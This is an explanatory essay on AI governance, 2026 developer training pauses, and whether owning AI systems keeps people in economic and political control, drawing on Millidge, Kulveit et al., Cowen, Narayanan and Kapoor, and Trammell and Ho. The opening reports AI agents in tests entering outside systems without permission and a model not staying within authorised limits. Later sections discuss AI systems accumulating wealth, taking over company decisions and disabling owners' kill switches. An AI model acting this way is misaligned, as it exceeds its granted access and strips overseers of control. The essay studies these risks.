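Later in 2026, developers paused some of their own work after AI agents in tests or training got into outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a wider pause of other training and all tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

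No regulator is known to have ordered these pauses. The companies' managers had the right to stop and knew what had gone wrong, so the pauses can't show whether formal control or knowledge matters more. They do show that a developer can stop, at least for a few weeks, which determinists tend to doubt. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would judge whether they were sufficient.

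A longer pause would be harder for one company to sustain. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But thezvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down unless its competitors do, and the company says its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones. Each developer may be able to stop its own work without being able to slow the field.

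### Binding laws and voluntary promises

The European Union has the broadest written powers over AI models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

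| Instrument | Main demands on developers | Maximum penalty | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A published safety plan and incident reports | $1 million per violation | No |
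| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | No |

The fines are modest for companies of this size. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion would be about $138 million. Losing the European market would hurt a developer far more. A developer could also respond to a strict demand by not releasing its next model in Europe, which would also hurt European customers.

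President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which Anthropic's experience in February suggests can do real harm. But that threat depends on who is president and what he cares about, while California's attorney general can sue under the same statute no matter who holds the office.

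Voluntary rules can also lead to binding ones. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a European code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. The European Commission can accept a developer's promises during an investigation and make them binding.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that AI rules often arrive after developers have made the important design choices. The incidents behind the 2026 pauses partly support this, since they happened during testing and training, while many legal duties concern models on the market. However, California's law also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Intervening late can still work, as it did with the Fable 5 order, which came after release.

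### Models that nobody can recall

None of these authorities could have recalled Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an *open-weight* model, copy it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government can still order websites to stop offering the model or forbid companies to use it, but it can't find and delete every copy. The Biden administration's short-lived January 2025 rule on chip exports would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights.

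How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged about three months. A year earlier, it had found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and a model that matches another on tests may still be less reliable in use.

If open-weight models still trail closed ones by about three months, withdrawing a closed model delays access to its abilities by a few months at most, unless governments also control the open-weight models that follow. That may be long enough to fix the security flaws the model can find, but not to keep its abilities from everyone who would misuse them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American attorney general can't easily sue.

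A short lag also weakens the developer. A customer who dislikes its terms can wait a few months and run a similar open-weight model without its permission. The short lag also makes pausing a bigger sacrifice, since two weeks is about 15% of a three-month lead. But a customer still needs expensive computers to run the largest open-weight models. Where those computers need chips that few companies can make, some influence passes from the developer to the chip suppliers and the governments that control them.

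### Rights that work without use

A government may get what it wants from a developer without giving an order. Suppose an official asks a company to delay a model, and the delay would cost the company $10 million. A formal order would cost $40 million, because the company would also have to stop selling the model to existing customers. Agreeing has the lower expected cost if the company thinks a refusal has more than a one-in-four chance of bringing the order. Outsiders would not see the government use its power, so the delay would look voluntary.

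OpenAI's restructuring probably worked this way. The attorneys general did not have to sue, because OpenAI and its investors knew that they could. Something similar may have encouraged the pauses after June, when the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model offline in an evening. But the developers also had their own reasons, including lawsuits, their reputation and the safety of their systems. To separate these motives, we would need to compare legally enforceable requests with similar requests that were not enforceable, and companies rarely publish either kind.

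But a threat doesn't always work. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand in February after he threatened it with two different laws, then obeyed Lutnick's order in June within hours. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up limits it considered essential to its purpose, and the company had good reason to think a court might side with it. Lutnick's order already had legal force, and Anthropic could obey it without giving up anything permanently.

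## Whether owning AI systems will keep people in control of the economy

When Anthropic argued with the Pentagon, people made the decisions on both sides. That may change if AI systems do most of the work people do now, including running companies. People could still own the companies, the data centres and the AI systems. On an optimistic view, they would live well on the returns and stay in charge, however capable the systems became.

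The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning everything at the start would be enough to keep people in control. He compares people in that position to Europe's landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to control the new economy too. Within a century or two they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries peacefully.

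### How an owner can lose ground

Part of Millidge's explanation is that capital changed form. A family that had managed farmland for generations had no special talent for choosing a good ironworks to invest in, and the highest returns came from businesses that had not existed before. Buying a small share of everything would have solved the problem, but that is difficult even now, because a stock-market index fund holds almost none of the newest start-ups. Today's owners of land and shares could likewise miss whatever becomes most valuable in an economy run by AI.

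Newcomers also keep some of the value they create, even when they rent everything they use. A field might be worth £50 a year to a farmer and £500 to a mill owner. If the landlord knows more about wheat than about cotton, and his neighbours also have fields to let, he might charge the mill owner £60 rather than almost £500. The mill owner can then save the other £440 towards a second mill. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up capital in much the same way, because human investors will be poor judges of what those systems can earn.

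Fast growth makes this worse for the original owners, since most of the wealth in a rapidly growing economy is new. They may also lose control before they lose ownership. Shareholders seldom know enough about a company to direct it, and they can do little more than stop the worst abuses. The managers have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. AI managers would know more and work faster than human ones, so Millidge thinks people could lose practical control of companies while still owning nearly all of them.

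He thinks people in an AI economy might grow much richer even as their share of all wealth shrank towards zero, just as many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did. He also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power.

### What happened to Britain's landowners

In the 1870s some 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books. Their wealth lasted longer than Millidge's comparison suggests. *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'* (Scott, 2020) reports the historian William Rubinstein's finding that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until at least 1914. By then Britain had been industrialising for well over a century.

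Scott studied a tax-office list of living people with incomes above £50,000 in 1928/9. The shipowner Sir John Ellerman, the son of an immigrant corn broker, was at the top with £1,553,000. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster had slipped to seventh and eighth place, with £360,000 and £336,000. About 90% of the people Scott could name had made or inherited their money in business. Scott's longer study, *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich* (2021), adds that only 8.2% of people in this income group depended mainly on landed estates in the early 1930s. The tax office treated an income of £50,000 as the return on £1 million, a 5% yield. Land usually yielded less, so the figures probably miss some landowners with property worth £1 million.

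Some of the people who overtook the landowners in wealth did so without owning the new machines. RightsDesk's description of Rubinstein's book *Men of Property* says the largest group of rich Victorians made their fortunes in commerce and finance, especially in the City of London. Scott found that eight sectors, including tobacco, brewing and shipping, had 42% of the millionaires in 1928/9 but 15.5% of business profits. In most of these sectors, companies had merged or formed cartels and were protected by a barrier to competition, such as a patent, a strong brand or control of distribution. Many of the new fortunes therefore owed as much to barriers to competition as to superior technology.

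Of the men with business fortunes on Scott's list, 86% were actively running businesses, which supports Millidge on one point by suggesting that passive owners did worse. But many of these men owned large stakes in the firms they ran, so their success doesn't show that managers had taken control from owners.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a study of the wealth that hereditary peers left at death, dates their decline later still. It found that peers did not become poorer during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in real terms or relative to others, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. The interwar average is misleading, though, because governments had given peerages to very rich businessmen, whose fortunes hid losses among the older families.

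*Golden Dolly*, in the London Review of Books, describes Rubinstein's directory of the 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000 in personal assets. The official records behind the directory are incomplete because they did not count land, so a duke with vast estates could look less wealthy than a banker.

Taxes explain much of what happened after 1914. Parliament raised the top rate of death duty from 8% in 1894 to 40% after the First World War and 80% by 1950. Rubinstein (2004) argues in *Loaded, landed and out of luck* that taxation largely determined what happened to the rich in the twentieth century. He cites a tax official who counted more than 1,000 millionaires in Britain in 1939 and only 36 in 1953. High taxes hit industrialists as well as landowners. The richest 1%'s share of wealth fell from 73% to 20%, according to the economic historian Neil Cummins in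 VoxEU, so landowners' losses were part of a much wider levelling of wealth.

British peers lost political power before they lost their money. Parliament gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and from 1872 the secret ballot stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that contained new taxes on land. In 1911 an Act of Parliament took away its power to block tax bills and its permanent veto over most other laws. The greatest landowners were still as rich as anyone in the country. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* attributes much of their loss of influence to new political parties and the limits on the Lords.

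Industrialisation helped to bring about those reforms. Manchester was a centre of the world's cotton industry but had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. Steamships and railways also brought in the cheap foreign grain that pushed down farm rents. But governments could limit both effects. Germany, which industrialised rapidly, taxed imported grain from 1879, and Prussia kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Prussian landowners held on to far more political power than British ones did. The two countries differed in many other ways, including the landowners' role in the army, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that factories alone brought down the British aristocracy.

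### How quickly a share shrinks

Millidge argues that if any value at all leaks to newcomers, the original owners will eventually be left with a tiny part of a growing economy. That is correct if nothing offsets the leakage, but it could take anywhere from a few years to a few thousand.

Suppose that people own everything at first and that total wealth doubles in each round. They lose a fraction *k* of their returns to AI systems, which reinvest the money and earn the same rate of return. Someone who starts with £100 earns another £100, keeps £100 × (1 − *k*) of it, and finishes with £200 − £100*k*. Total wealth has doubled, so each round multiplies people's share of it by 1 − *k*/2. After *n* rounds the share is (1 − *k*/2)ⁿ, which reaches one-half when

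*n* = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *k*/2)

| Returns lost to AI systems | Doublings until people's share halves | Time if wealth grows 3% a year | Time if wealth doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | about 3,200 years | 138 years |
| 20% | 7 | about 150 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 2.4 | about 57 years | 2.4 years |

At 1%, people would have plenty of time to notice the problem and change the rules, but at 50% in an economy that doubled every year, they would lose half their share before many countries held their next election.

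History is a poor guide to which row to expect. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that new businesses create. But most of the rest goes to other people, such as founders and their employees, and only what AI systems kept for themselves would count as leakage here. When industrialists became richer than dukes, for example, the aristocracy's share of wealth fell but humanity's did not.

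People could also fall behind by spending more than AI systems do. Suppose nothing leaks, but people spend a fifth of their returns and AI systems reinvest everything. People's wealth grows by 80% in a round while the AI systems' wealth doubles. If the AI systems began with 1% of all wealth, they would have as much as people after about 44 rounds.

A tax could stop the decline. If governments take a fraction *t* of the AI systems' returns and give it to people, and growth doesn't slow, people's share never falls below *t* ÷ (*k* + *t*). With leakage (*k*) of 20%, a tax of 20% would leave people with at least half of all wealth, and a tax of 5% with at least a fifth. Millidge's result therefore depends largely on whether governments would still collect such a tax and spend it on their citizens.

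### Whether an AI system can own anything

The mill owner in the example could put his £440 in the bank, but an AI system generally cannot open a bank account in its own name. If it earns £1 million for a company, the money belongs to the company. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. As long as such rules hold, AI systems have no legal way to accumulate the wealth that Millidge argues they would gain.

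Lawmakers could let AI systems hold resources of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes doing this through the "A-corp", a legal entity for AI agents. The paper accepts that AI systems might come to control a large part of the economy this way, but argues that AI will become more important to the economy with or without A-corps. Governments could tax A-corps and help people who had lost their jobs. These taxes might do less damage than current ones, because people may choose to work less when they are taxed more, while AIs may have no preference for leisure. People could also still vote and regulate AI.

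The law may already have gaps. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American rules might let software control a company with no human members, though other lawyers disagree. Cryptocurrency also creates a practical problem, because an AI system that has the secret key to an account can spend the money in it, regardless of who legally owns that money.

An AI system can also direct how property is used without owning it. If a pension fund lets an AI system choose its investments, the pensioners still own the fund, but the system has real authority over its money and affects which companies can raise capital.

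How much this would harm the owners depends on how closely the AI systems' interests match theirs. A Victorian duke could not buy an industrialist who would work only for the duke's benefit. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, each owner would have managers and investment advisers as good as anyone else's, and the disadvantages that Millidge describes would mostly disappear. His argument therefore holds only if AI systems have aims of their own or owners can't tell when they are getting bad advice.

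### Losing the power that comes from being useful

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. It distinguishes two ways people keep economies and governments working roughly in their interests. People have explicit controls, such as voting, going on strike or refusing to buy a product, and they also have implicit control because companies and governments cannot function without them.

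A government needs citizens to pay taxes, fight in its army and staff its offices, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies make. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

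If AI systems did most of the work, people's explicit controls would weaken too. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott does little harm if the customers have no money. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on what to propose, how to write it and what existing law means. Voters would have trouble judging a policy that their representatives couldn't explain.

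Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control of the economy through ordinary competition, without AI systems conspiring against them. A company that insists on having people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once workers expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes them easier to replace.

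Early prosperity would not be a reliable sign that people were keeping their influence. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining human work more productive, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Kulveit and colleagues call one possible result relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

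Kulveit and colleagues argue that one remedy, taxing the AI economy to pay everybody an income, would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They compare it to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Giving governments more power to regulate AI's effects on culture would create a similar danger, because it would also let them decide what their citizens could read and hear.

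Dependence doesn't always lead to a loss of control, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

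Two later papers question how the process would unfold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, saying they all assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. During that period, some people would still be useful, and influence might pass to people skilled at using AI before any passed to the AI systems themselves.

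### People who already live without working

Many people receive an income today although nobody needs their labour. A child with a trust fund gets dividends from companies she knows nothing about. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that nearly all developed countries make large payments to people who are elderly, disabled or destitute, and see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. Each rich person who evades tax today faces a legal system that other rich people pay for, and the same arrangement could keep protecting people who don't work.

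Pensioners are a serious but imperfect counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people they need. In many countries they vote more than the young do, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. If nobody worked, almost every voter would want the payments to continue. But that support would protect the payments only if elections still decided anything, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

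Rentier states give mixed evidence. Many governments funded mainly by oil are undemocratic, but Norway has stayed a democracy. It already had a strong parliament when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, which suggests that democratic institutions can survive oil wealth if they already exist. Norway's case doesn't show that people could build such institutions after the government had stopped needing their taxes. Norwegians also still work and pay a lot of tax, which they wouldn't do in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

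Alaska shows how insecure a payment from the state can be. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans could vote him out, but they had no individual right to the money.

Trust-fund children and pensioners also have very little say over the businesses that support them. Their cases are good evidence that people could keep an income without working, but weaker evidence that they would keep influence. If everybody lived like a well-treated pensioner, life might be pleasant, but people would have less power to object if they were treated worse.

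### Whether capable systems would gain power

In *Gradual Empowerment?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against someone who isn't a criminal. AI systems in China and America also seem to him unlikely to cooperate against people. Because developers can copy good models cheaply, he expects "checks and balances forever", with many competing systems and plenty of human owners.

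Cowen's point about collusion is a good answer to fears of a coordinated takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their argument doesn't require coordination. Competition among AI systems would not necessarily help people, because it could push companies to stop employing and consulting them. Horses lost most of their jobs in the early twentieth century even though tractor and lorry makers competed fiercely.

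His historical question is harder to answer, because people cannot lose the ability to steer the economy as a whole if nobody ever had it. They could still lose implicit control, which never depended on anybody steering. A baker who wants only to make money still produces bread that people like, because they are the ones who pay for it. If people had much less to spend, the baker's incentives would change, even though no one had taken a decision away from the customers.

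In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish how capable an AI system is from how much power it has to change the world around it. Even a system that is very good at managing money has no power over a company's money until somebody gives it access. They think safety efforts should concentrate on limiting this power, and they reject the idea that a more capable system must escape control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and monitoring the results. Companies would have a reason to pay for this work, because a badly controlled system makes costly mistakes.

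This distinction fits the earlier history well. IBM's engineers were more capable than Microsoft's in 1981, but that did not give them control of the personal computer. The distinction also explains why access to bank accounts, factories and computer networks matters more than test scores.

Two kinds of evidence from 2026 count against relying too heavily on ownership to keep people in control. AI agents got into outside computer systems, which suggests that a capable system may sometimes obtain access for itself, though their developers responded by pausing some work, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have hoped. Code reviewers were also overloaded, which suggests that monitoring AI may become a common job without giving the people who do it much influence over the result.

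Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they are right, even substantial leakage would take generations to matter, as it does in the 3% column of the table above. They therefore disagree with Millidge partly about speed and partly about whether anyone will choose to build AI systems that act for themselves.

### How much control citizens would have

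Millidge wants governments to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and funding themselves without human oversight. Trammell and Ho instead ask how to divide the wealth if AI and robots can do nearly all work. They leave aside how much tax the state would raise and rank ways of sharing the wealth by how much control over capital each would give citizens. The table lists them from least control to most.

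| Scheme | What citizens would control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also owns shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and machines that they could redirect or shut down |

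A basic income leaves people dependent on the government's power to tax, and the government might lose the revenue from a company that moved abroad. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned pool of investments) that held shares in the company would still receive dividends and could vote at shareholders' meetings. Individual shareholders would have the same rights without relying on the state to use them.

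The order is only approximate. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic fund with large holdings might give citizens more control than millions of small shareholders acting separately. A person with a few shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them, and a professional fund could study them on everyone's behalf. But the fund would also give the government even more power over the economy, which is the danger that Kulveit and colleagues see in every solution that relies on the state.

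Citizens who owned shares would also face the problem that managers know more than owners. They might have the right to replace a company's AI management but be unable to tell whether they should. Any human or AI adviser they hired would have to be competent and on their side. Voting rights would still be useful against obvious abuses, as they are for shareholders now.

Unlike the other schemes, the kill switch would give owners a practical ability as well as a legal right. Trammell and Ho compare it to a strike, since owners could withdraw their machines as workers withdraw their labour. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and that devices for destroying important equipment would be very risky if badly designed. One person shutting down one machine would have little effect, so citizens would have to act together, as strikers do. Somebody would also have to ensure that the AI systems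 running the equipment could not disable the switches.

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons why a government might not simply give people cash and let those who want control buy shares. People used to living on wages may save too little, and a few owners with most of the capital could endanger everyone else's freedom. Large funds can also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and a state could probably install kill switches more cheaply than millions of separate owners.

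They urge people to use these options before the range of politically feasible ones begins to shrink. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason to expect this. Citizens can bargain hardest for shares, votes and legal protections while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes.
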